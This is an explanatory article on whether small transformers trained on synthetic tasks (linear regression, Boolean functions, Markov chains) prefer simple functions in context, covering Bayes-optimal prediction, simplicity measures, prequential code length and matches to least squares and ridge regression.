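# Simplicity preferences of transformers that learn synthetic functions in context

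## What does it mean for a model to prefer simple functions in its prompt?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions on a body of data. A trained language model can also infer a rule from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat" and then ends on "chien"; the model answers "dog".

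Examples rarely determine a single rule. If 1 maps to 2 and 2 maps to 4, the rule could be doubling, which maps 3 to 6, or raising 2 to the given power, which maps 3 to 8. People often choose the simplest rule that fits, a habit known as Occam's razor. It is hard to tell from commercial language models whether transformers do something similar, because nobody can specify the mix of tasks in their training text. Researchers therefore train small transformers from scratch on computer-generated tasks, so that they know every rule the model could have been trained on and how often each one appears.

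### A new function for every prompt

Many of these experiments follow a recipe from Garg and colleagues. The experimenter chooses a function class, which means a family of functions together with a distribution for drawing one of them, and a second distribution for drawing inputs. In the linear case each function has a weight vector $w$ of $d$ numbers, each input $x$ is also a list of $d$ numbers, and the label is the sum $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$. Both $w$ and $x$ come from a standard normal distribution. (The entries of $w$ belong to the problem and have nothing to do with the transformer's own weights.)

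For every training sequence the computer draws one function $f$, draws inputs $x_1$ to $x_{k+1}$, and lists each input followed by its label. The transformer has to predict each label from what stands before it: the first with no examples to go on, the second with one, the last with $k$. Each position in the network depends only on earlier positions, so a single pass delivers all the predictions. Training minimises their average error:

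$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left(\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\ell\big(M_\theta(P^i),\,f(x_{i+1})\big)\right)$$

Here $M_\theta$ is the transformer with weights $\theta$, $P^i$ is the prompt containing the first $i$ examples and the next input, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, such as the squared difference between prediction and label. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the functions and inputs that the computer might draw.

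After each small adjustment of the weights the computer discards its functions and draws new ones. Garg and colleagues used 20-dimensional inputs, a transformer with 9.5 million weights, and 64 sequences at each of 500,000 steps, which comes to 32 million different weight vectors. Storing them would help little, because the next prompt involves yet another. The loss falls when the network gets better at working out the function from the examples. For the test, the experimenters freeze the weights, draw functions that the model has not met, and record the error after one example, after two, and so on. (On linear functions it came close to the error of least squares, the textbook method.)

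To save time, Garg and colleagues began training with weight vectors confined to a few dimensions and gradually added more. Starting with simpler functions could itself create a preference for them. But Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, used the same kind of schedule and report that longer training without it reaches the same optimum, so the schedule is unlikely to be the source of any lasting preference.

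The recipe also works for other kinds of data. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, applied it to Boolean functions, which turn a string of bits into a 0 or a 1, and replaced the squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for a model that outputs probabilities. Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the last few, do not need separate inputs and labels. The computer draws a table of transition probabilities and generates a sequence from it, and the transformer predicts each symbol from the ones before. In all these cases, a task is what the transformer has to infer from one prompt, which may be a weight vector, a Boolean function or a transition table.

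### The best possible predictor

The loss has a minimum that theorists can describe without knowing anything about transformers. Take one prompt $P$ that ends in the query $x$. Many functions could have produced the examples in it, some more probably than others, and the posterior is the distribution over functions once the examples are known. If the model outputs the number $m$, its expected squared error on this prompt is

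$$\mathbb{E}\big((f(x)-m)^2 \mid P\big)=\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\mid P\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}(f(x)\mid P)-m\big)^2 .$$

The first term does not contain $m$, so no model can reduce it. The second is zero when $m$ equals the posterior mean, which is the average of the candidate functions' answers, weighted by each function's posterior probability. A sufficiently flexible model can choose $m$ separately for every prompt, so the predictor that does best on each prompt also minimises the whole loss. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, call the first term, averaged over prompts, the Posterior Variance and the second the Bayes Gap. The Bayes Gap measures how far a trained model is from the posterior mean.

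With log loss the model outputs a probability distribution $q$ over possible labels and pays $-\log q(y)$ when the label turns out to be $y$. Let $p$ be the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the candidate functions' distributions over labels, again with posterior weights. The expected penalty on a prompt is then

$$H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $H(p)$, the entropy of $p$, lies outside the model's control, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ is never negative and reaches zero only at $q=p$. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, prove this for prompts of inputs and labels. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set out the same argument for sequences of symbols.

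Suppose two functions remain possible. One has posterior probability 0.8 and gives the label 1, and the other has probability 0.2 and gives 0. Under squared error, an answer of 1 has an expected loss of 0.2, while an answer of 0.8 has the minimum, 0.16. Under log loss, the best output puts probability 0.8 on the label 1. In both cases the Bayes-optimal predictor averages the candidates' predictions, weighted by posterior probability, instead of choosing one, so its answer may match no candidate. Saying that a model "prefers" a function therefore means that its predictions are closer to that function's than to the other candidates'.

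The blending extends to training on several function classes at once. Panwar and colleagues show that the best answer is then a weighted average of the answers that would be best for each class alone. If the computer picks class $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, and $p_i(P)$ is the probability of the prompt under that class, the weight of the class is

$$\beta_i=\frac{\alpha_i\,p_i(P)}{\sum_j \alpha_j\,p_j(P)} .$$

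None of these formulas includes a term for simplicity. A Bayes-optimal predictor weights a simple function by its posterior probability, which depends on the pretraining task distribution, the distribution of tasks during training. A real transformer may not match this predictor. Genewein and colleagues name two conditions for doing so: the network can express the optimal predictor, and training fully converges. Prompts that never occur in training also do not contribute to the loss, so the loss does not directly constrain the model's predictions on them. A trained model's predictions may therefore imply a learned prior, a distribution over tasks before any examples arrive, that differs from the pretraining task distribution.

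### Learning in the prompt and learning in the weights

The term "simplicity bias" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In ordinary training, or in-weights learning, a network is trained on many examples of one fixed function and stores what it learns in its weights. The bias then affects which function the trained network computes, among those that fit the training data. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in this sense. During in-context learning, the weights are frozen and each prompt is a separate learning problem. The bias then affects which function the network applies to the query after processing the examples in the prompt.

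*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the separation with two predictors. The in-weight predictor uses only the query and has a stored answer for each possible query. The in-context predictor outputs a weighted mixture of the labels in the prompt, with a small uniform share added. Swapping the labels in the prompt therefore changes only the in-context predictor's answer.

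Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, concluded that transformers have different inductive biases for information in the prompt and information in the weights, so a bias in one kind of learning need not appear in the other. The two are still connected, because training the weights produces the in-context learner. Training might, for instance, favour a simple procedure for turning prompts into predictions, but a simple procedure can return complicated functions. Copying the label of the nearest example takes one line to describe, yet the resulting function has as many pieces as the prompt has examples.

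### Measures of simplicity

For linear functions, the oldest measure of simplicity is the norm (length) of the weight vector, which experimenters usually square to get $w_1^2+\dots+w_d^2$. With fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many weight vectors fit the labels exactly, and minimum-norm least squares selects the shortest, as *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) points out. Another measure is the number of active dimensions, meaning nonzero entries of $w$. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) treats vectors that use only the first half of the dimensions as simple and vectors that use all of them as complex.

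Squared norm and the number of active dimensions can disagree about which function is simpler, even on a very small problem. If the prompt contains only one example, the input $(1,1)$ with label 2, the weight vectors $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$ both fit it. The vector $(1,1)$ has the smaller squared norm (2 versus 4), but $(2,0)$ has fewer active dimensions (one versus two).

For functions of a single number, Panwar and colleagues use Fourier series, sums of waves on an interval from $-L$ to $L$:

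$$f(x)=a_0+\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(a_n\cos\frac{n\pi x}{L}+b_n\sin\frac{n\pi x}{L}\Big)$$

The highest frequency $N$ measures a function's complexity, and a function with a low $N$ has few wiggles. For Markov chains, the measure is the order, which is the number of preceding symbols that the next one depends on. With an alphabet of $V$ symbols, a chain of order $k$ has $V^k(V-1)$ free probabilities, so with three symbols an order-1 chain has 6 and an order-3 chain has 54. One can estimate these probabilities from a prompt by counting how often each symbol follows each run of $k$ symbols. These counts are n-gram statistics, with bigrams for order 1 and tetragrams for order 3.

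Classes defined by the number of active dimensions, highest frequency or Markov order are nested, meaning that the larger class contains every function in the smaller one. For example, an order-1 Markov chain is an order-3 chain whose probabilities don't depend on the two older symbols. A model that always used the more complex class could therefore fit every prompt generated by either class.

Boolean functions call for something else, and the usual choice is average sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function $f$ at an input $x$ is the number of bits whose flipping, one at a time, changes the output. The average over all $2^n$ inputs of length $n$ is

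$$s(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\#\{\,i : f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\},$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. Three bits are enough to see how it works. Compare copying the first bit, taking the majority of the three bits, and parity, which reports whether the number of ones is odd or even.

| Inputs | Copy the first bit | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 1 each | 2 each | 3 each |
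| 110, 101, 011 | 1 each | 2 each | 3 each |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Average over the 8 inputs | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |

The copying function depends only on the first bit. Majority has a sensitivity of 2 at 110, because flipping either 1 changes the output to 0 and flipping the 0 changes nothing. At 000 and 111, no single flip changes the majority. Parity changes with every flip, so no function can score higher. If the eight inputs are the corners of a cube, average sensitivity, which the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) also call total influence, is $n$ times the share of edges whose two ends have different outputs. Of the cube's 12 edges, that is 4 for copying, 6 for majority and 12 for parity. Some authors divide the score by $n$, which gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output.

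A function that depends on only $k$ of its input bits has an average sensitivity of at most $k$, so functions of few bits count as simple. The average doesn't show how sensitivity varies across inputs. Majority has a higher average than copying, yet it has two inputs at which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged, while copying has none. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) therefore record how many inputs have each sensitivity.

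The most general measure is description length. Its purest form is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. No algorithm can compute it for every object, and Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, note that practitioners use proxies instead, such as the norm of the parameters. One computable bound is the prequential code length, the total number of bits needed to encode data when each item is predicted from those before it. According to Bhattamishra and colleagues' 2022 paper, low sensitivity implies low Kolmogorov complexity, but the converse can fail. For example, a program of a line or two computes parity, which has the highest possible sensitivity. Because the measures can disagree in this way, a claim that transformers prefer simple functions means little unless it names the measure.

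### Where a preference can show

Many prompts reveal nothing about a model's preference. If only one candidate fits the examples, a good learner has to use it. If several fit but give the same answer to the query, the answer doesn't show which one the model used. In the example above, with input $(1,1)$ and label 2, the query $(3,3)$ doesn't distinguish the two vectors because both give 6. With the query $(1,0)$, the shorter vector gives 1 and the sparser one gives 2. If the prompt also included an example with input $(1,0)$ and label 2, only $(2,0)$ would fit both examples, so the prompt would no longer reveal a preference.

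Deora and colleagues build their linear test on this observation. They generate labels from a vector that uses only the first half of the $d$ dimensions, and supply at least $d/2$ but fewer than $d$ examples, or 10 to 19 when $d=20$. In that case, least squares in the first ten dimensions and minimum-norm least squares in all twenty both fit the examples perfectly, but they generally disagree on a new input. With 20 or more examples, both methods find the same vector, so the test can no longer distinguish between them.

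With Boolean functions, the experimenter can choose each input. For example, one candidate function might copy the first of five bits, and the other might take the majority of the second, fourth and fifth. Both output 1 on 11010 and 0 on 00101, so these inputs can serve as examples. On 10100, copying gives 1 and majority gives 0, so it is a suitable query.

Markov chains are less clear-cut, because a random sequence never fits a transition table exactly. When the source has order 1, estimates from bigram and tetragram counts both approach the true probabilities as the prompt grows. They differ in short prompts because the tetragram estimates rest on few observations. For example, 300 symbols from a three-letter alphabet provide about a hundred observations for each single preceding symbol, but only about eleven, on average, for each run of three. The distance between the model's output and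 each set of estimates shows which one the model follows.

A clear preference for simple functions does not show where the preference comes from. Suppose a transformer predicts 1.9 for the query $(1,0)$ above, close to the sparse vector's 2. If the Bayes-optimal predictor for its training tasks also predicts 1.9, the training tasks account for the whole preference. If that predictor gives 1.5, the transformer favors sparse vectors more than its training tasks justify, and the extra preference must come from the architecture or from the way training adjusts the weights.

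## Why would training on prediction favour simple hypotheses?

Although the formulas for the Bayes-optimal predictor contain no term for simplicity, the loss it minimises can also be read as the length of a compressed message, and short messages correspond to simple descriptions. Elmoznino and colleagues use this reading to argue that a transformer trained to predict the next example learns to infer simple functions from its prompt. Part of their argument is an exact identity, while the rest depends on what "simple" means.

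### Descriptions in two parts

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a dataset $D$ in as few bits as possible. With a two-part code, the sender first transmits a probability model $p$ and then the data, with short codewords for the outcomes that $p$ makes likely. An outcome of probability $p(d)$ takes about $-\log_2 p(d)$ bits, so the total is

$$L(p)-\log_2 p(D),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits that describe the model. A more elaborate model shortens the total only if it saves more bits on the data than its description adds.

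A fair-coin model, which needs almost no description, encodes ten coin flips with eight heads in 10 bits. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.8 encodes them in 7.2 bits, but stating the 0.8 to two decimal places takes about 7 more, so the fair coin has the shorter total. With 800 heads in 1,000 flips, the fair coin needs 1,000 bits and the other model about 729, including the 7 for stating 0.8. The simpler model therefore has the shorter total only when data are scarce.

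Elmoznino and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity $K(p)$ for the first term and define an ideal learner that returns the model with the smallest total. Because $K(p)$ is uncomputable, they instead use prequential coding, which transmits the data without transmitting a model.

### Coding by prediction

In prequential coding, the sender and the receiver agree beforehand on a learning algorithm $T$. The sender encodes the first item with the algorithm's starting guess. Both sides then run $T$ on that item, arrive at the same model and use it for the second item. They run $T$ again on the first two items to get a model for the third, and so on to the end. If $p_i$ is the model that $T$ returns after $i$ items, the prequential code length is

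$$L_{\text{preq}}(D;T)=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}-\log_2 p_i(d_{i+1}).$$

This sum is the area under the curve that plots the bits needed to encode the next item against the number of items seen. It still includes the bits needed to learn the model, because the receiver predicts poorly at the start and the early items therefore take more bits to encode.

A standard learning rule for coin flips predicts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ flips. If the first three flips are heads, its log loss is 1 bit on the first, 0.58 bits on the second and 0.42 on the third. For eight heads and two tails, its total loss is 8.95 bits, 1.7 more than if it had predicted heads with probability 0.8 on every flip.

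Elmoznino and colleagues then replace $T$ with a transformer. After it has processed $i$ examples, its activations encode the inferred model, and its output for the next query is that model's prediction. The log loss on a training sequence is the sum of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the transformer gave to each successive label, which is the prequential code length of the labels. The inputs add nothing to this length because the receiver already has them. Training the weights to reduce the loss therefore shortens the code on average over the training tasks. Squared error also equals the code length, up to constants, if one treats each output as the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance.

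### The chain rule and marginal likelihood

In Bayesian statistics the same sum has another name. The marginal likelihood of a function class is the probability it gives to the observed examples, averaged over all functions in the class. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole dataset is the product of each item's probability given the items before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

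$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log_2 P(d_i\mid d_1,\dots,d_{i-1})=-\log_2 P(D),\qquad P(D)=\int P(D\mid f)\,\pi(f)\,df.$$

Here $\pi$ is the distribution of functions in the class. The left side is the prequential code length of a Bayesian predictor, and the right side is the negative log marginal likelihood. The coin rule above is the Bayesian predictor for a coin whose bias $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Averaging $\theta^8(1-\theta)^2$ over all $\theta$ gives 1/495, and $-\log_2(1/495)$ is 8.95 bits, the same total as before.

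*A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (2020) credits this reading to the statistician Philip Dawid, who published it in 1984. It follows that the class with the highest marginal likelihood is also the best sequential predictor of the data. Marginal likelihood also penalises free parameters that aren't needed to explain the data, which matters when one class contains another. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) connects marginal likelihood to learning speed, because a class that predicts well after a few examples has a small area under its loss curve, and so a high marginal likelihood. For an exact Bayesian predictor of independent examples, this area is the same whatever order the examples arrive in. That isn't guaranteed for a trained transformer, and Elmoznino and colleagues note that the order of the data can change the code length substantially.

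No predictor encodes the data in fewer bits than the Bayes-optimal one, on average over the pretraining task distribution. If that predictor favours simple functions, its posterior weights already contain the preference, and describing the loss as a code length adds no further preference.

### Cheap to encode, given the training tasks

To get from a short code to a simple function, the argument needs further assumptions. A prequential code length is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data only after one adds the description of the learning algorithm:

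$$L_{\text{preq}}(D;T)+K(T)\ge K(D).$$

The learner's own complexity, $K(T)$, is close to zero for gradient descent, which is a short program. It could be much larger for the transformers in Elmoznino and colleagues' experiments, which have more than two million trained weights. Elmoznino and colleagues answer that training on many datasets stops the network from memorising any one of them. That is true, but the weights can still store whatever the datasets have in common, and a function may then have a short description because the weights already hold most of it. The Alignment Forum post *llm in context learning as approximating solomonoff* cites an argument by the AI researcher Shane Legg that a predictor must itself be complex to learn complex sequences, which suggests that a large $K(T)$ is hard to avoid. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues,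 2026), a later paper by much of the same group, acknowledges that description length depends on the learner, which may contain any amount of prior knowledge about the task.

The complexity of the inferred model is even harder to measure. A common estimate is the area between the error curve and its final level. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses this estimate for neural networks but calls it heuristic, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference need not bound anything. After the ten coin flips, for example, the learning rule predicts heads with probability 3/4. The flips take 7.3 bits to encode under that fixed prediction, so the estimate for the model is 8.95 minus 7.3, or about 1.6 bits. No ordinary programming language can express "heads with probability 3/4" in 1.6 bits, so the figure makes sense only if the receiver already has the learning rule.

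Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured how much the training tasks matter. They trained one small transformer on coins that came up heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, equally often, and another on coins whose probability of heads ranged from 0 to 1. They tested both models on the same sequences from coins of the first kind. Over 256 predictions, the first model's total log loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two corresponding exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits. The shortest program for a coin that comes up heads with probability 0.2 is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the training tasks.

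The effect can also run against simplicity. A fair coin is about the simplest random source, yet the Bayes-optimal predictor for coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 predicts it poorly. The predictor soon assigns a higher probability to whichever side is ahead, and its long-run average loss on a fair coin is 1.32 bits per flip, when 1 bit is achievable. This kind of training favours hypotheses that the training tasks made probable, whether or not they have short programs.

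Elmoznino and colleagues consider their account more general than the Bayesian one because it doesn't require the training tasks to come from a well-defined distribution and allows for transformers that depart from the Bayes-optimal predictor. They also object that a Bayesian can explain any result afterwards by assuming the network started with a suitable prior. In reply, Genewein and colleagues call the two views largely equivalent, since Bayesian inference also works with distributions over programs. They add that classical Bayesian inference has its own automatic Occam's razor, though its measure of simplicity is not Kolmogorov complexity.

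The objection about convenient priors is weaker for synthetic tasks than for commercial language models, whose training tasks nobody can list. With synthetic tasks the prior is known, so the Bayesian account can be tested and found wrong. Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on sequences of 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of values that followed two separate Markov chains. They then tested it on sequences whose labels had been shuffled to remove this structure. From the training tasks alone, they calculated that a Bayesian predictor would keep losing 2.237 bits per symbol more than a predictor that knew the source, however long the prompt. After 1,024 symbols, this excess loss was 2.309 bits for the transformer and 2.299 bits for the exact Bayesian predictor.

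### Predicting new examples or old ones

If the compression argument is right, a model that learns by predicting new examples should infer simpler functions than one that learns only to fit the examples it already has. Elmoznino and colleagues tested this by training the same transformer in two ways. In the usual version, the query was a new input. In the other, it was an input that had already appeared in the prompt, so the loss rewarded a good fit to old examples.

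A standard transformer could do the second job by finding the matching input and copying its label. The experimenters blocked this shortcut with a bottleneck. The transformer had to condense the examples into 128 numbers, and a separate small network predicted the label from those numbers and the query. Both versions used this design and were trained on 10,000 tasks with 1,000 examples each.

There were three kinds of task:

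- **Linear regression.** Inputs had three dimensions. The weights and the intercept came from a standard normal distribution, and the labels contained noise with variance 0.04.
- **Sums of three sinusoids.** The frequencies were the same in every task, and only the three amplitudes changed.
- **Mastermind.** As in the board game, the task was defined by a secret code, here of eight digits with six possible values each, which makes about 1.7 million codes. Each example paired a random guess with two counts: digits correct in value and position, and digits correct in value regardless of position.

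On new tasks with short prompts, the model trained on new examples had the lower error in all three cases. The gap was small for linear regression and larger for sinusoids and Mastermind, and it closed as the prompt grew. Tasks with more unknowns did not always have a larger gap, since a linear task has four unknowns and a sinusoid task has only three. When the experimenters gave the sinusoid tasks more input dimensions, the gap widened and took more examples to close.

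We would expect this pattern if simplicity matters most when data are scarce. But we would also expect it without any theory of simplicity, because the test measured error on new examples, and only one of the two models was trained to reduce that error. Error curves alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The polynomial experiment showed the inferred functions directly. Its tasks were noisy polynomials of degree at most one, or at most three, and a list of coefficients extending to much higher degrees replaced the 128-number summary. With 15 examples in the prompt, the model trained on old examples used the high-degree terms to fit the noise, while the model trained on new examples stayed close to the true line or cubic.

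In this case, training on new examples led to simpler functions, as measured by degree. But no training task contained a term above the first or third degree, so the Bayes-optimal predictor for these tasks sets all higher coefficients to zero. The experiment shows that a model trained to predict new examples infers functions with the low degree of its training tasks, whereas a model trained to fit old examples does not. Testing for a preference for low degree itself would require including high-degree polynomials in training and checking whether the model still used them less than the Bayes-optimal predictor does.

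Elmoznino and colleagues also tried a milder change, on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose symbols depend on states the observer can't see. They computed the loss only on the second half of each sequence, so the model never trained on short prompts. As they had expected, it did worse on short prompts than a model trained with the full loss. Beyond 100 symbols, where both models had been trained, they found no statistically significant difference, and they concluded that the full loss had not produced a simpler model in this setting.

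### Where the in-context learner falls behind

Training is meant to minimise code length, but a real network may not achieve this. Elmoznino and colleagues compared their transformers with in-weights learning, in which gradient descent trains a new five-layer network on the examples of a single task. With few examples, the transformers had lower error on all three kinds of task. On linear regression, this held even when the gradient-trained networks used weight decay or early stopping. With many examples, the gradient-trained networks caught up, and on Mastermind they overtook the transformers.

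The paper presents the result at short prompts as support for its theory, but the comparison was uneven. The transformer had trained on thousands of tasks of the same kind, while the other network started from random weights and had to learn even that a linear function was linear. Part of the transformer's advantage must come from this prior knowledge, which $K(T)$ is meant to count.

For the result at long prompts, they suggest that the transformer lacked capacity. It fits the examples in a single pass, whereas gradient descent can continue for as long as it helps. The fitted function is also held in the network's activations, which are far fewer than its weights. (GPT-4, a large pretrained language model, did worse on Mastermind than the small transformers.)

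Gradient-trained networks may make a similar trade-off. Marty and colleagues model ordinary training as a two-part code, whose length is a fixed number of bits to describe the model plus some excess bits for every example it predicts imperfectly. If a complex model takes 50 more bits to describe but saves half a bit per example, it gives the shorter total code after 100 examples. They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits that carried additional clues, such as a colour that often went with the right answer. As the training set grew, the networks moved from simple clues to more complex and more predictive ones, in the order predicted from the estimated code lengths. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) applies a single measure to in-context learning and fine-tuning. It treats the error curve of a model that has a text in its prompt and that of a model fine-tuned on the text as two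 prequential code lengths for the same material.

The same loss also produces better or worse compression depending on the network and the data. When Elmoznino and colleagues removed the bottleneck, the transformer was the only design they tried that did well on Mastermind. On hidden Markov models, it did worse than Mamba, a type of network that processes a sequence by updating a fixed-size memory.

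In one of Feder and Urbanke's experiments, a small network failed to find the simpler explanation. Each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of values, one with two options and one with eight, and the two values followed separate Markov chains. The assignment of pairs to symbols changed with every sequence, so the model had to infer it from the prompt. A predictor that identifies the pairs must estimate 58 free probabilities, while one that treats the symbols as a single chain must estimate 240. The table gives the excess loss per symbol after 1,024 symbols, relative to a predictor given the true source.

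| Predictor | Excess loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Eight-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.0402 and 0.0397 |
| Bayesian predictor that infers the pairs | 0.0378 |

The two-layer transformers did slightly worse than a predictor that ignores the hidden structure. The eight-layer transformers nearly matched the predictor that uses it, but they had also trained on more sequences, so depth may not explain all of the improvement.

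Larger models still have trouble with short prompts, where simplicity should help most according to the compression argument. In *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025), Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues trained transformers of four sizes on a family of about 12,000 hidden Markov models, small enough for an exact Bayesian calculation. The transformers matched the Bayesian predictor for the first few symbols, diverged from it while many of the hidden Markov models were still possible, and approached it again as evidence accumulated. The divergence was smaller in larger transformers but occurred at every size. Training with more short sequences did not significantly reduce it.

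One proposed explanation is that a transformer spends roughly the same computation on every prediction, although averaging over thousands of candidates takes more computation than applying the only one left. A predictor designed with this in mind samples several guesses about the task and averages the resulting predictions. This brought the small transformers closer to the exact Bayesian answer, but the largest transformer did better without it.

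## Which estimator do transformers match in linear regression?

In linear regression, averaging over infinitely many candidate functions takes no more computation than fitting one. When the weight vectors come from a normal distribution, the average reduces to ridge regression, which statisticians have used since 1970. Experimenters can therefore compare a transformer's predictions with the exact Bayes-optimal ones on any prompt.

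### Least squares, ridge regression and the Gaussian prior

Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the $k$ example inputs, and let the vector $y$ hold their labels. Least squares looks for the weight vector $w$ with the smallest total squared error, $\|y-Xw\|^2$. With fewer examples than dimensions, and if no input is a combination of the others, the shortest exact fit is

$$w_{\text{MN}}=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y .$$

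The minimum-norm solution is a weighted sum of the example inputs. Every other exact fit adds a component perpendicular to all of those inputs, which makes the weight vector longer without changing its predictions for the prompt's examples.

Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda>0$ on length. It minimises $\|y-Xw\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$, and its solution is

$$w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

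As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm one.

The penalty may look like an arbitrary compromise, but ridge regression is exactly Bayes-optimal for a common kind of training task. Suppose the computer draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$ (a Gaussian prior) and adds normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each label. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of $w$ is proportional to the prior density times the probability of the labels:

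$$p(w\mid X,y)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|y-Xw\|^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\tau^2}\Big)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big[\|y-Xw\|^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\|w\|^2\Big]\Big).$$

The square bracket is the ridge objective with $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$. Completing the square turns it into

$$(w-w_{\text{ridge}})^\top(X^\top X+\lambda I)(w-w_{\text{ridge}})+\text{constant},$$

so the posterior is a normal distribution centred on $w_{\text{ridge}}$. The best prediction for a query $x$ under squared error is therefore $w_{\text{ridge}}^\top x$. Noisier labels raise the penalty, because the examples are less reliable. A wider prior lowers it, because long weight vectors are more plausible. (Papers differ in how they write the penalty. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) averages the error over $M$ examples instead of summing it, and the same penalty then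 appears as $\sigma^2/M$ for a prior variance of 1.)

Suppose a prompt has a single example, with input $(1,1)$ and label 1. Every weight vector with $w_1+w_2=1$ fits it, and the shortest is $(0.5,0.5)$. If the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25, the ridge penalty is 0.25. By symmetry, both ridge weights equal the same number $a$, and solving $2a+0.25a=1$ gives weights of about $(0.44,0.44)$. Ridge regression therefore predicts 0.89 for this input instead of 1, since part of the label may be noise.

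Without noise, the posterior mean is the minimum-norm solution. The example fixes the component of $w$ along $(1,1)$ and leaves the perpendicular component, along $(1,-1)$, with its prior distribution. That distribution has mean zero, so averaging over the remaining candidates removes the perpendicular component and leaves the shortest vector that fits the example.

### The experiments of 2022

Garg and colleagues tested their transformer on noiseless linear functions in 20 dimensions. They divided the squared error by 20, so always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Minimum-norm least squares has an expected error of $1-k/20$ after $k$ examples, which is 0.5 after ten and zero after twenty. The transformer's error fell at a similar rate, reaching 0.02 after twenty examples and 0.0006 after forty. Averaging the labels of the nearest examples gave far worse predictions. The transformer also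 could not have relied on a weight vector memorized during training, because even the best match among the 32 million in its training data would leave an error of about 0.2.

They also held the examples fixed and varied the query. The gradient of the prediction with respect to the query gives the weights the model applies near that point. This gradient pointed almost exactly along the minimum-norm solution, regardless of the number of examples. When the query was perpendicular to all the example inputs, so that the prompt contained no information about its label, the model predicted values close to zero, as the posterior mean does.

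*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* compares a 16-layer transformer, trained on 8-dimensional functions, with textbook methods including nearest neighbours, one step of gradient descent, ridge regression with several penalties, and least squares. On noiseless data, least squares was the closest match by a wide margin. For almost any number of examples, the squared difference between its predictions and the transformer's, divided by the dimension, was less than 0.01. The match held even with fewer than eight examples.

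The same paper then trained models on noisy labels, varying the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the prior variance $\tau^2$. In every combination, the ridge penalty that best fitted the transformer's predictions was the Bayes-optimal one, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. This is stronger evidence than the noiseless match, because a method with a fixed penalty could not have followed the changes in the training tasks.

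Panwar and colleagues later confirmed the matches with least squares and ridge regression in 20 dimensions. *Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (2026) reports that its comparison transformer came within about 1% of the Bayes-optimal ridge predictor in 25 dimensions, given 50 slightly noisy examples.

A transformer can keep the penalty that suited its training data even when a different one would predict better. Garg and colleagues tested their model on labels with noise of variance 1, for which the best predictor is ridge regression with a penalty of 1. The model had been trained without noise, and its predictions stayed close to least squares. Its error also peaked when the number of examples was near the number of dimensions, as the error of least squares does on noisy data.

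### Small models and early stopping

Smaller transformers gave different results. In the noiseless experiments of *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, the closest match depended on the number of layers:

| Layers | Closest textbook method on noiseless data |
|---|---|
| 1 | One step of gradient descent (a poor fit in absolute terms) |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

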